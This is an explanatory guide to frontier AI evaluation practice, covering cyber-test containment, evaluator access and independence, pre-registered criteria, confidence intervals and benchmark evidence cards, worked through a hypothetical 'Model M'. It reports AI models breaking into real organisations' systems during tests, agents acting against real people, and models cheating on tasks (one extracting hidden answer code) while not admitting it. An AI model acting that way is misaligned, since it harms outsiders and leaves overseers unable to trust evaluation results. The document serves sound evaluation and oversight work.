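In 2026, models reached real organisations' systems during several cyber evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet. OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. The models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

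Besides harming outsiders, an error like this makes the results hard to interpret. If a model leaves the exercise to attack a real website, its score no longer measures how well it can attack the simulated one. An error inside the test network can have a similar effect. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The successful runs are therefore stronger evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold than about one who starts outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

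"Internet access: off" in a settings file only records what someone intended, so before the first run, a person who didn't build the environment should try to reach an outside address from within it. They should also check that the names and addresses in the exercise don't belong to anyone real, and after the runs they should read traffic logs that the model could not have altered. This takes perhaps half a day, and the configuration record should include that person's name.

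Even an accurate record doesn't make a test safe. In another incident in July, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access to reflect what a capable human attacker could use. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI has since tightened how it grants internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop such actions as they happen. AISI is also reviewing its designs so that containment doesn't depend on a model staying within limits, according to SecurityBrief UK.

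### What the evaluators could reach

The dossier also needs to record what the evaluators could access, which can differ between models even within one study. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company. The evaluators could read the full reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before it answers) of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. If two models behaved equally well, the result would be more reassuring for the one whose reasoning the evaluators had read, because they could check it for signs that the model had recognised the test.

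Reasoning traces can also omit important behavior. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat by exploiting a task or its environment. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore need the complete log of what the model did, because with only a score they would count a successful cheat as an ability.

Some kinds of access let evaluators answer questions they otherwise could not. With permission to fine-tune the model, they can train away its refusals and see what it can do without them. With information about the training data, they can check whether the test tasks appeared in it, which would make a high score weaker evidence of ability. With access to several checkpoints, they can see whether a worrying behaviour is growing.

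Signatories of the EU Code have to provide much of this. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its reasoning traces and raw internal values. They should also have the system prompt, relevant training data, past results, and enough staff and computing power. Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified independent external evaluators with adequate access, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The developer may not store or analyse the external evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission, which makes it harder to train the model on their tests.

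Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the access and resources that internal and external teams had, and how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. External evaluators can send the account of their own access directly to the AI Office. This seems useful, because a developer might describe the access as generous even if the evaluators found it restrictive.

The Code leaves much to judgement. It uses "adequate" and "as appropriate" throughout, and it gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable evaluation period for most risks and methods, not as a minimum. A dossier should therefore state exactly what access the evaluators had, such as "nine working days, no fine-tuning, reasoning traces for half the runs", so that readers can decide whether it was adequate.

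### Independence and freedom to publish

An evaluator who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Appendix 3.5 lists three qualifications for external evaluators, covering expertise, information security and confidentiality, but none covers financial ties to the developer. However, Measure 7.4 lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within their confidentiality obligations.

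Anthropic's policy sets a stricter standard for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The organisation's revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. But they review a report and may never test the model, and the policy requires a full review only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. A developer could apply the same rules to its evaluators, but it might struggle to find enough who qualify, because few organisations have the skills and many of those work for the developers.

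Internal evaluators can't be independent in this sense. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the assessment team from the development team, which helps somewhat. The record should state who the evaluators report to and whether any of them also worked on the model.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report all this. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. The evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations for each of these.

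They also checked 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. Only 7 specified the evaluators' access and resources. Only 3 included any information on how the developer had chosen the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and that information was mostly about people hired to provide human comparison scores. None gave obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which a result expires. The newest report dates from February 2025, so practice may have improved since.

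For a signatory of the Code, the most useful additions in an audit card are the fields on selection and payment and the obsolescence criteria. The Code says when a signatory must update a whole Model Report, but an audit card attaches expiry conditions to each evaluation. Staufer and colleagues suggest criteria such as substantial fine-tuning, changes to system components and changes in how people use the model. They accept that the extra reporting takes up evaluators' limited time. However, test software can record much of the configuration automatically.

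### From checkpoint 7 to checkpoint 9

Developers often keep training a model while others test it. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to AISI's published results for GPT-6.2 Astra by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests. Stricter safeguards should lower the risk, but outside readers can't tell from this reply whether the underlying model also changed.

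Model M's team has the same problem. It tested checkpoint 7, and the developer wants to release checkpoint 9. The simplest answer would be to release checkpoint 7, and the team should ask whether that is possible before it plans any new tests. Suppose the developer refuses because customers need the improvements. The team then compares the two configuration records and finds four differences, all invented:

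- The developer trained checkpoint 9 on long coding tasks.
- It also trained the model to refuse fewer legitimate questions about computer security.
- The system prompt has a new sentence telling the model to assume that customers who mention security testing have permission.
- Customers can now spend 10 million tokens on a task, twice the budget in the tests.

For each difference, the team asks which claims it could make false. If a change could only reduce the risk, such as adding a second classifier to an otherwise identical system, the team can keep the old result as a cautious estimate. If a change could increase the risk, or nobody knows its effect, the team repeats the tests relevant to those claims. The amount of training is a poor guide to a change's effect, because even brief training on the wrong thing could remove many refusals.

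The Code has a similar rule for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Such a model must score no higher than a reference model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and must have no known differences that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. Model M's developer couldn't claim this exemption by comparing checkpoint 9 with checkpoint 7, because an unreleased checkpoint that hasn't completed the full assessment does not qualify as a reference model. The team can still use the test as a rule of thumb. Checkpoint 9 fails it regardless of benchmark scores, because looser refusals and new coding skills are known differences that could plausibly help an attacker.

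| Evidence | Claim | Relevant change | Decision | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What novices manage with ordinary search tools | C1.1 | None | Keep | 0 |
| Benchmark tasks on entry | C1.2 | Coding training; larger budget | Repeat without safeguards | 2 |
| Trial of novices with and without the model | C1.2 | Coding training; larger budget | Keep if the repeated benchmark stays within a margin fixed beforehand; otherwise repeat | 0 or 25 |
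| Copies of small office networks | C1.3 | Coding training; larger budget | Repeat without safeguards, at 10 million tokens | 5 |
| Expert review of what criminals sell | C1.4 | None | Keep | 0 |
| Red-teaming with disguised requests | C2 | Looser refusals; new sentence in the system prompt | Rerun the recorded attacks, then look for new ones | 10 |
| Monitoring rehearsals with planted misuse | C3 | Different answers for the output classifier to screen | Repeat one rehearsal | 1 |

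The necessary repeats take 18 working days, or about 10 if different people do them at the same time. Repeating everything would take at least 25 working days because of the trial with novices.

The decision about that trial is the weakest in the table. Checkpoint 9 might be much better than checkpoint 7 at explaining each step to a beginner without solving any more benchmark tasks, so the benchmark would not detect the improvement. If the team keeps the old trial, it should record this as an open defeater of C4 and name whoever accepted it. Repeating the trial with a few novices would be a reasonable compromise, although it could detect only a large change.

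The repeated tests also need some new elicitation. The team spent two weeks adjusting its prompts to checkpoint 7, and they may work less well on checkpoint 9. An unchanged score could then mean that the model improved while the elicitation got worse. The team should set aside a day or two to try new prompts, and check that the version without refusals comes from checkpoint 9 rather than from the old copy.

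Just before launch, the release engineer compares the hash of the checkpoint that will serve customers with the hash in the record, and checks the system prompt, tools and classifier settings line by line. The team repeats the comparison whenever the developer changes the released model. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for its safety must finish a new assessment before the change reaches the market.

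## How are success criteria fixed before the results are known?

Before Model M's team repeats its tests on checkpoint 9, it should write down which results would establish each claim, which would refute it, and what it will do if a result is unclear. Someone who already knows that the model scored 16 percent can easily find reasons to set the limit at 20, and may sincerely believe them.

### From a policy limit to a criterion

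Evaluators can rarely test the limits in safety policies directly. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. It quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, which includes automating whole cyber operations "against reasonably hardened targets". An evaluator still has to decide which targets are reasonably hardened and how often the model must succeed against them.

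A measurable criterion needs six parts. The right-hand column gives the criterion for C1, the claim that the model without safeguards cannot materially help a novice. The figures are invented.

| Part | Question | Model M's criterion for C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of concern | What should the model be unable to do? | Materially raise a novice's chance of breaking into a small organisation |
| Proxy task | What can the team test instead? | 150 tasks on getting into simulated office systems |
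| Comparison group | Whose results give the score a meaning? | People who have finished a short course in security testing, who solve 30 percent |
| Threshold | Which score is low enough? | 20 percent |
| Statistical rule | How sure must the team be? | The upper end of the 95 percent interval lies below the threshold |
| Consequence | What follows from each result? | Pass: C1 can support the release. Fail or unclear: the release must rest on C2 |

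These tasks cover only getting in. C1 needs a separate criterion for reaching the valuable records, so passing this one is necessary but not sufficient.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's policy compares it with existing public research and tools such as internet search. As public tools improve, Amazon's baseline rises and the same model will seem to add less, even if attackers are becoming more dangerous overall. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns of a similar "ratcheting" effect when developers compare new models with ever more capable old ones. Model M's team avoids a moving baseline by using human results from a fixed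 date.

To be complete, a numerical criterion needs a statistical rule and a reason for its threshold. xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, allows deployment if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal benchmark. This is much easier to check than "reasonably hardened", but it has no statistical rule. If a system answered 4 of 100 such queries, its true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 percent. The same policy requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure. This limit is equally precise, but a reader would want to know why a model that lies 45 percent of the time on this test is acceptable.

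### Ruling a capability in or out

A score below a rule-out threshold counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a score above a rule-in threshold counts as strong evidence that the model has it. Under STREAM, a developer should state any such thresholds, justify them briefly and say whether it set them before or after the test.

The two thresholds can differ, and many tests have only one. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can solve problems in laboratory work. Science undergraduates score 60 percent, so the developer treats a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. But a score of 60 percent or more is only minor evidence that it has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

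Model M's entry benchmark has the same limitation. Its tasks are easier than real break-ins, so a high score doesn't show that M would help a real novice. The team tests that on the copies of small office networks. If M gets into at least three of ten networks with only the instructions a novice could write, the team will treat the capability as present and withdraw C1, whatever the benchmark score.

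Many results will fall between the thresholds, so the team has to decide beforehand what an unclear result means. In August 2026, early tests of GPT-6 Astra left OpenAI unable to rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, though it had not concluded that Astra had reached it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and continued testing. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for a definite answer before restricting the work, Astra would have been under weaker controls during those weeks.

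### How large should the safety margin be?

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to define risk tiers, which are levels of capability used to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may use other criteria for some risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for cyber offence or the other three risks they must always assess.

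When signatories apply their criteria, they must include a safety margin that takes account of:

- errors in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- safeguards that people might get around, switch off or subvert.

The margin must be "appropriate", but Measure 4.1 sets no minimum size. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it, and then reassess the risks. They must do the same if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so barely passing on release day may not be enough.

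Past assessments can help a team choose the margin. Suppose the developer's previous model solved 8 percent of the entry tasks before its release and 12 percent a year later, when people had built better tools for it. If M's rate also rises by half, a true rate of 20 percent at release would become 30 percent after a year, which is the level of the comparison group. The team therefore sets the threshold at 20 percent.

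This margin covers abilities that the testers missed and tools that appear later. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who leave room for better techniques, limit how long their results are valid, or do both. Model M's team does both, and the margin only has to last the twelve months until the result expires. Safeguard failures belong in the margin for C2, not C1, because the team runs the C1 tests without safeguards.

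One earlier model provides little evidence for a margin. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, and a margin of one half would not cover an error that large. The team should record why it chose the margin and still look for faults in its own test software.

### Why the scoring rules come first

A fixed threshold does little good if the team can choose how to score the test afterwards. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can keep running.

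METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
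|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a policy had required a time horizon below 50 hours, a team that chose the scoring rule after seeing these figures could have chosen whether the model passed. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

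The right scoring rule depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the claim is about software engineering, a model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do the work. In a hacking test, reading an off-limits file is close to the skill the team wants to measure, and real attackers have no reason to follow the rules of the exercise. Counting every attempt to read such a file as a failure could make a dangerous model look safe.

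Model M's team writes the following scoring rules before the run:

- A task counts as solved if M gets in through any weakness that a real small office could have, even if the test designers didn't intend it.
- If M takes the answer from the scoring software, the team fixes the fault and repeats the task.
- If this happens on more than ten tasks, the whole result counts as unclear.
- The team repeats attempts that end in a crash or a refusal, but counts those that reach the token limit as failures.

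The last rule depends on the token limit being generous enough, so the team uses the limit that customers will have.

### Pre-registration and falsification conditions

Pre-registration means recording the criteria before the test in a way that others can check. McCaslin and colleagues describe it as "stating which testing outcomes would increase a system's risk level" before the evaluations begin. The developer can publish the criteria or share them with a credible third party. Other sciences have widely adopted the practice in response to the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated published studies and could not reproduce many of the findings.

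A falsification condition is a result that would overturn a conclusion. It can be broader than the success criterion for a benchmark because it may involve several tests or evidence from outside the tests. STREAM asks a report to state "what evidence could have 'falsified' the conclusion(s)" and whether the developer pre-registered this interpretation. A dossier needs the pre-registration itself, because STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, and a developer could get full marks by admitting that it had not pre-registered anything.

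McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a developer shares its conditions with the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The developer will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40 percent of the time.
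- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat for at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stricter safeguards.

These conditions are clear, and outsiders could check most of them. But if they count equally, a model that raised novices' success by 80 points and whose safeguards failed every time would meet only two conditions, and the risk level would stay the same. Model M's team should instead give each claim its own falsification conditions, since a strong result on one claim can't always make up for a failure on another.

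The team will withdraw C1 if M gets into at least three of the ten office networks, if novices with M do materially better in the trial than novices without it, or if the lower end of the benchmark interval is above 30 percent. To meet the last condition, M would have to solve at least 57 of the 150 tasks. With such a score, the team could no longer honestly claim that M doesn't help real novices, though the score wouldn't prove that it does. The team also needs to put a number on "materially better", such as a rise of 10 percentage points, before anyone sees the trial's results.

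The team can pre-register its criteria and scoring rules without publishing anything useful to attackers. It puts them in a file, sends the file to an outside evaluator and publishes only the file's hash. Anyone who later receives the file can check it against the hash. This takes perhaps an hour.

Because Model M's team already has results from checkpoint 7, people who haven't seen those results should choose the threshold, as with the claims. If everyone on the team has seen them, an outside specialist could propose the threshold.

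Signatories to the EU Code must describe their risk tiers in a safety framework. They must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Neither deadline depends on when testing starts, so a signatory could meet both deadlines and still decide details of its criteria after seeing some results.

### Model M's result

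M solves 24 of the 150 tasks, or 16 percent. This is below the 20 percent threshold, but 150 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that the team could have used. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its two ends are:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.16 and n = 150, this becomes:

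(0.1728 ± 0.0601) ÷ 1.0256

The interval therefore runs from about 11.0 to 22.7 percent. The upper end is above 20 percent, so the result does not establish C1. M would have passed with 20 solved tasks or fewer.

A more familiar formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It gives a similar answer here, but it works badly with small samples or very low scores, and its interval has zero width if the model solves no tasks. The team should therefore specify the formula as well as the confidence level.

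Evaluators should also calculate beforehand how often a weak model would pass. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would pass about 93 percent of the time with 150 tasks but only about 43 percent of the time with 50, so a 50-task test would often be inconclusive even for a model well below the threshold. A model that scored 16 percent would need about 385 tasks to pass.

Once the team knows the result, it may be tempted to rescue C1. The team set aside the margin below the comparison group's 30 percent for missed abilities and later tools. If it now accepts 22.7 percent because that is still well below 30, it will use the margin for sampling error and leave nothing for them. Switching to a 75 percent interval would lower the upper end to 19.7 percent and pass M, but only by accepting a much larger chance of error than the team had agreed to.

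Adding tasks until M passes is harder to recognise as a mistake, because more data is usually better. But if the team checks the result after each batch and stops at the first pass, M has several chances to get a low score by luck. The team could instead pre-register a new test with 400 fresh tasks and report both results, which would be a reasonable use of time if C2 turned out to be weak.

The interval also assumes that the tasks are independent. If 40 of them rely on the same faulty login page, they provide less information than 40 tasks with separate weaknesses would, so the calculated interval is too narrow. The interval doesn't show whether the tasks resemble real break-ins, either.

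C1 may still be true, but the release now depends on C2, the claim that the safeguards block enough misuse, and on C3 and C4. The team should fix the criterion for C2 before the new red-teaming starts, because after that the team will be under more pressure to find that the safeguards work.

### When may a criterion change?

Some developers doubt that fixed numbers suit a field that changes this quickly. In a policy quoted by METR, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts". Anthropic, in an earlier version of its policy, declined to set a threshold for cyber operations in advance because the right level was not yet clear.

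Tests can also stop being informative. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not find a clear upper limit. Every strong model, including those that pose little danger, will fail a rule-out criterion that depends on such a test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs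 useful. A threshold based only on automatically checked tasks would have missed this weakness and could also miss a strength.

A precise threshold can also distract evaluators from a test's weakness as a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of experts who believe the main obstacle for attackers is inventing a new biological threat. A model might fail every test of invention and still help attackers in a way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, each of which stays below the threshold on its own.

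Testers may find something that no criterion anticipated. Suppose they notice that M writes emails that persuade receptionists to reveal passwords, although none of the 150 tasks involves email. It would be foolish to ignore this just because M had met its criteria. Anyone can still raise it as a reason to stop, because fixed criteria limit only the reasons for saying that a claim has passed.

These objections justify changing criteria, but the team should date and explain each change and show the results under the original and new criteria side by side. Measure 1.3 of the EU Code similarly requires each update to a safety framework to have a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed.

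OpenAI's experience shows why readers need to see both versions. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to revise it, and OpenAI described its new safety measures as stricter. But a developer that wanted to escape its own limits would also rewrite them at this point. Outsiders can tell whether a developer is updating its limits or escaping them only if they can compare the old and new thresholds and see how the same model does under each.

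A legitimate correction can make a result worse. If Model M's team discovered that a server fault had made 12 of the 150 tasks impossible, the team would be right to remove those tasks. M would then have solved 24 of 138 tasks, or 17.4 percent, and the upper end of the interval would rise from 22.7 to 24.6 percent. The dossier should show both results and the date the team found the fault.

The team can adopt a stricter criterion immediately. If a change would make a claim easier to establish, someone with no stake in the release should approve it, and the team should test the claim again on tasks it hasn't used before.

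## What should an evidence card for a benchmark contain?

People who never saw the test will copy Model M's result, 24 of 150 tasks solved, into summaries and slides. An evidence card should give them enough information to use the number correctly. For a benchmark, the card needs ten fields: the claim, what the test measures, the items, the grading, the configuration, the result with its uncertainty, the baseline, known flaws, the interpretation, and links to the raw logs.

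STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, covers most of these fields. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. They needed only a few sentences to write sample answers for many of the criteria, so the card is little work for a team that kept good records during the test, though a team that didn't may be unable to complete it.

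### The claim, the measurement and the items

The claim field holds the claim's number in the register. For M's entry benchmark, this is C1.2, the claim about getting in. Recording the number makes it harder to cite the result as evidence for a neighbouring claim that none of the 150 tasks tests, such as C1.3, the claim about reaching the valuable records.

The next field describes the skill the benchmark measures and why the tasks are a fair substitute for the real step. The benchmark's name is rarely enough. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers could not tell whether these questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan. One sample question, with the dangerous details removed, would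 have helped. STREAM requires a sample and, for full credit, a statement of whether it is representative. An unusually easy sample would make a low score look more reassuring than it is, so the team should pick one of about average difficulty.

The items field gives the number of tasks, how the team chose them and what kind of answer they require. If a team ran only the 50 hardest tasks from a set of 400, a reader who didn't know this would underestimate the model. The type of answer also affects grading. The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, separates multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones, which have many possible correct responses and are often harder to grade objectively.

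Even two multiple-choice formats can lead to different conclusions about the same models. The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 percent in a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

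Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling, so they could no longer show an improvement. This is plausible but not certain, because OpenAI had also used an earlier, slightly different set of questions. OpenAI did state the format in its report, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But few readers would have known what difference the format made.

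Including a guesser's expected score on the card is a simple way to show the difference. On a question with five options, a guesser has a 20 percent chance of picking the one correct answer, but only about a 3 percent chance of picking the correct set when any number of options may be right. M's tasks offer no options, so a guesser would score close to zero.

### Grading and configuration

The grading field shows who or what decided whether each answer was correct, and how the team checked those decisions. Grading can hide an ability if it is too rigid, for example by rejecting a correct answer in unexpected units, or reward guesswork if it is too lenient.

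When people grade the answers, the card should give their number and qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. When another model grades them, the card should name that model and compare its grades with those of experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably. A developer that uses its previous model to grade its new one could therefore get inflated scores.

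In one of STREAM's sample answers, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlate with the automated ones at about 0.8. This seems to be enough for full credit, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias. If the automated grader gave every answer 20 points fewer than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect and the scores would be far too low. The team should also report the average difference between the two sets of grades.

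A program scores M's tasks by checking whether M has retrieved a code hidden inside the simulated office, so no one has to judge quality. The program could miss a break-in if M got in but never looked for the code, so a second program searches the log of every failed attempt for signs of entry. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), also recommends that evaluators disclose how far people checked the automated scoring.

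The configuration field can be short because the full configuration record already exists. It should link to that record and list the few settings a reader most needs to know, such as which safeguards were off. It should also state whether the team tested other versions of the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, which suggests that training away a model's refusals can reduce its abilities. A team that tests only the version without refusals could therefore underestimate the model.

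### The result and the baseline

Without an interval, people are more likely to rank models by differences that may be due to luck. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. If both attempted the same tasks, comparing their results task by task is more informative than comparing the intervals. Suppose an older model solves 17 of 150 tasks and a newer one solves the same 17 and 7 more. Their intervals overlap heavily, at about 7 to 17 percent and 11 to 23 percent. But if the models were equally able, each of the seven tasks on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all seven favoured the same model would be under 2 percent. So the team should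 keep the result of every task as well as the total.

The card also has to state what counts as success. M solved 24 of 150 tasks (16 percent) at least once in ten attempts, but it succeeded in 7 percent of all 1,500 attempts. These figures, like the others about M, are invented. A reader who compared M's 16 percent with another model's single-attempt score would overestimate M.

Under STREAM, a report should give results for major, safety-relevant variations in the test conditions or state that the evaluators tried none. This makes it harder to report only the most convenient result. With half the token budget, M solved 20 tasks, which would have met the criterion for C1.2. The team had specified the customers' full budget beforehand, so the result that counts is the 24 tasks M solved with that budget. The card includes both results, which also alerts readers that M's score was still rising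 as the budget grew.

An evidence card should include a baseline, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. They acknowledge that the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, which makes Gemini look better by comparison.

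To prevent such mismatches, the card should describe the human test in as much detail as the model's, including who the people were, how the team recruited them, how much time and which tools they had, and what incentive they had to try hard. People who were tired or badly paid would set the baseline too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. For M's claim, choosing a comparison group that was too skilled would be the worse mistake, because the team derived its threshold from that group's score and would have set it too high.

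### Known flaws, interpretation and logs

For each known flaw, the card should show whether it probably makes the score too high or too low. A claim that a model lacks a capability relies on a low score, so the dangerous flaws are those that lower it. McCaslin and colleagues cite work on several biology benchmarks where scores levelled off well below 100 percent, which suggests errors in the benchmarks themselves. If such errors made 15 of 150 tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 90 percent. A weaker model would lose points too, but its low score would give readers no reason to suspect the benchmark.

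Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks in a model's training data, has the opposite effect, because the model can score higher by remembering answers. ISED recommends holding back a large part of a benchmark from publication, then comparing scores on the public and private parts. Contamination is less of a problem when the developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because a model that scores low even with some remembered answers is probably weak. Contamination would be much more serious if the developer wanted to show that M could help defenders.

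The interpretation field should include one sentence that other people can quote, because otherwise they will write their own. That sentence should state the claim and the success criterion without going beyond what the result supports. STREAM also calls for a forecast of how performance might improve over the next three to six months, how long the safety team had to consider the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases left only hours or days for this review, and a reader may reasonably give less weight to an interpretation written that quickly.

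Finally, the card should link to the complete log of each attempt, the scoring programs and the script that calculated the interval, so that a reader can check everything else on the card. Logs of successful break-ins could serve as instructions, so the team has to restrict access to them. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for developers who need to fix the weaknesses. The team can write the full card first and remove sensitive details for outside readers. STREAM does not penalise a developer for withholding such details if the developer confirms in its report that it shared them with an independent party, which then vouches for them.

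### Three published schemes

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation of the results. On each criterion, a report scores 0, 0.5 for the minimum content, or 1 for further detail. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

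*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter format for all the evaluations of one model, based on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. An EvalCard lists the languages and types of input and output the developer tested, then gives a benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each ability. It also has sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want a clear procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team that has to respond. This would be useful on an internal card too, because a colleague who spots a mistake may not know whom to tell.

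Their sample cards have no place for intervals or human baselines beside the scores, so they don't contain enough information for a release decision. They do make gaps easy to see. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, "N.A" appears as the metric for 6 of 11 capability benchmarks and in every entry for safety tests and outside assessments. A dossier should avoid "N.A", because it could mean that a field doesn't apply, that nobody recorded the information or that the developer is withholding it. These have very different implications for the release.

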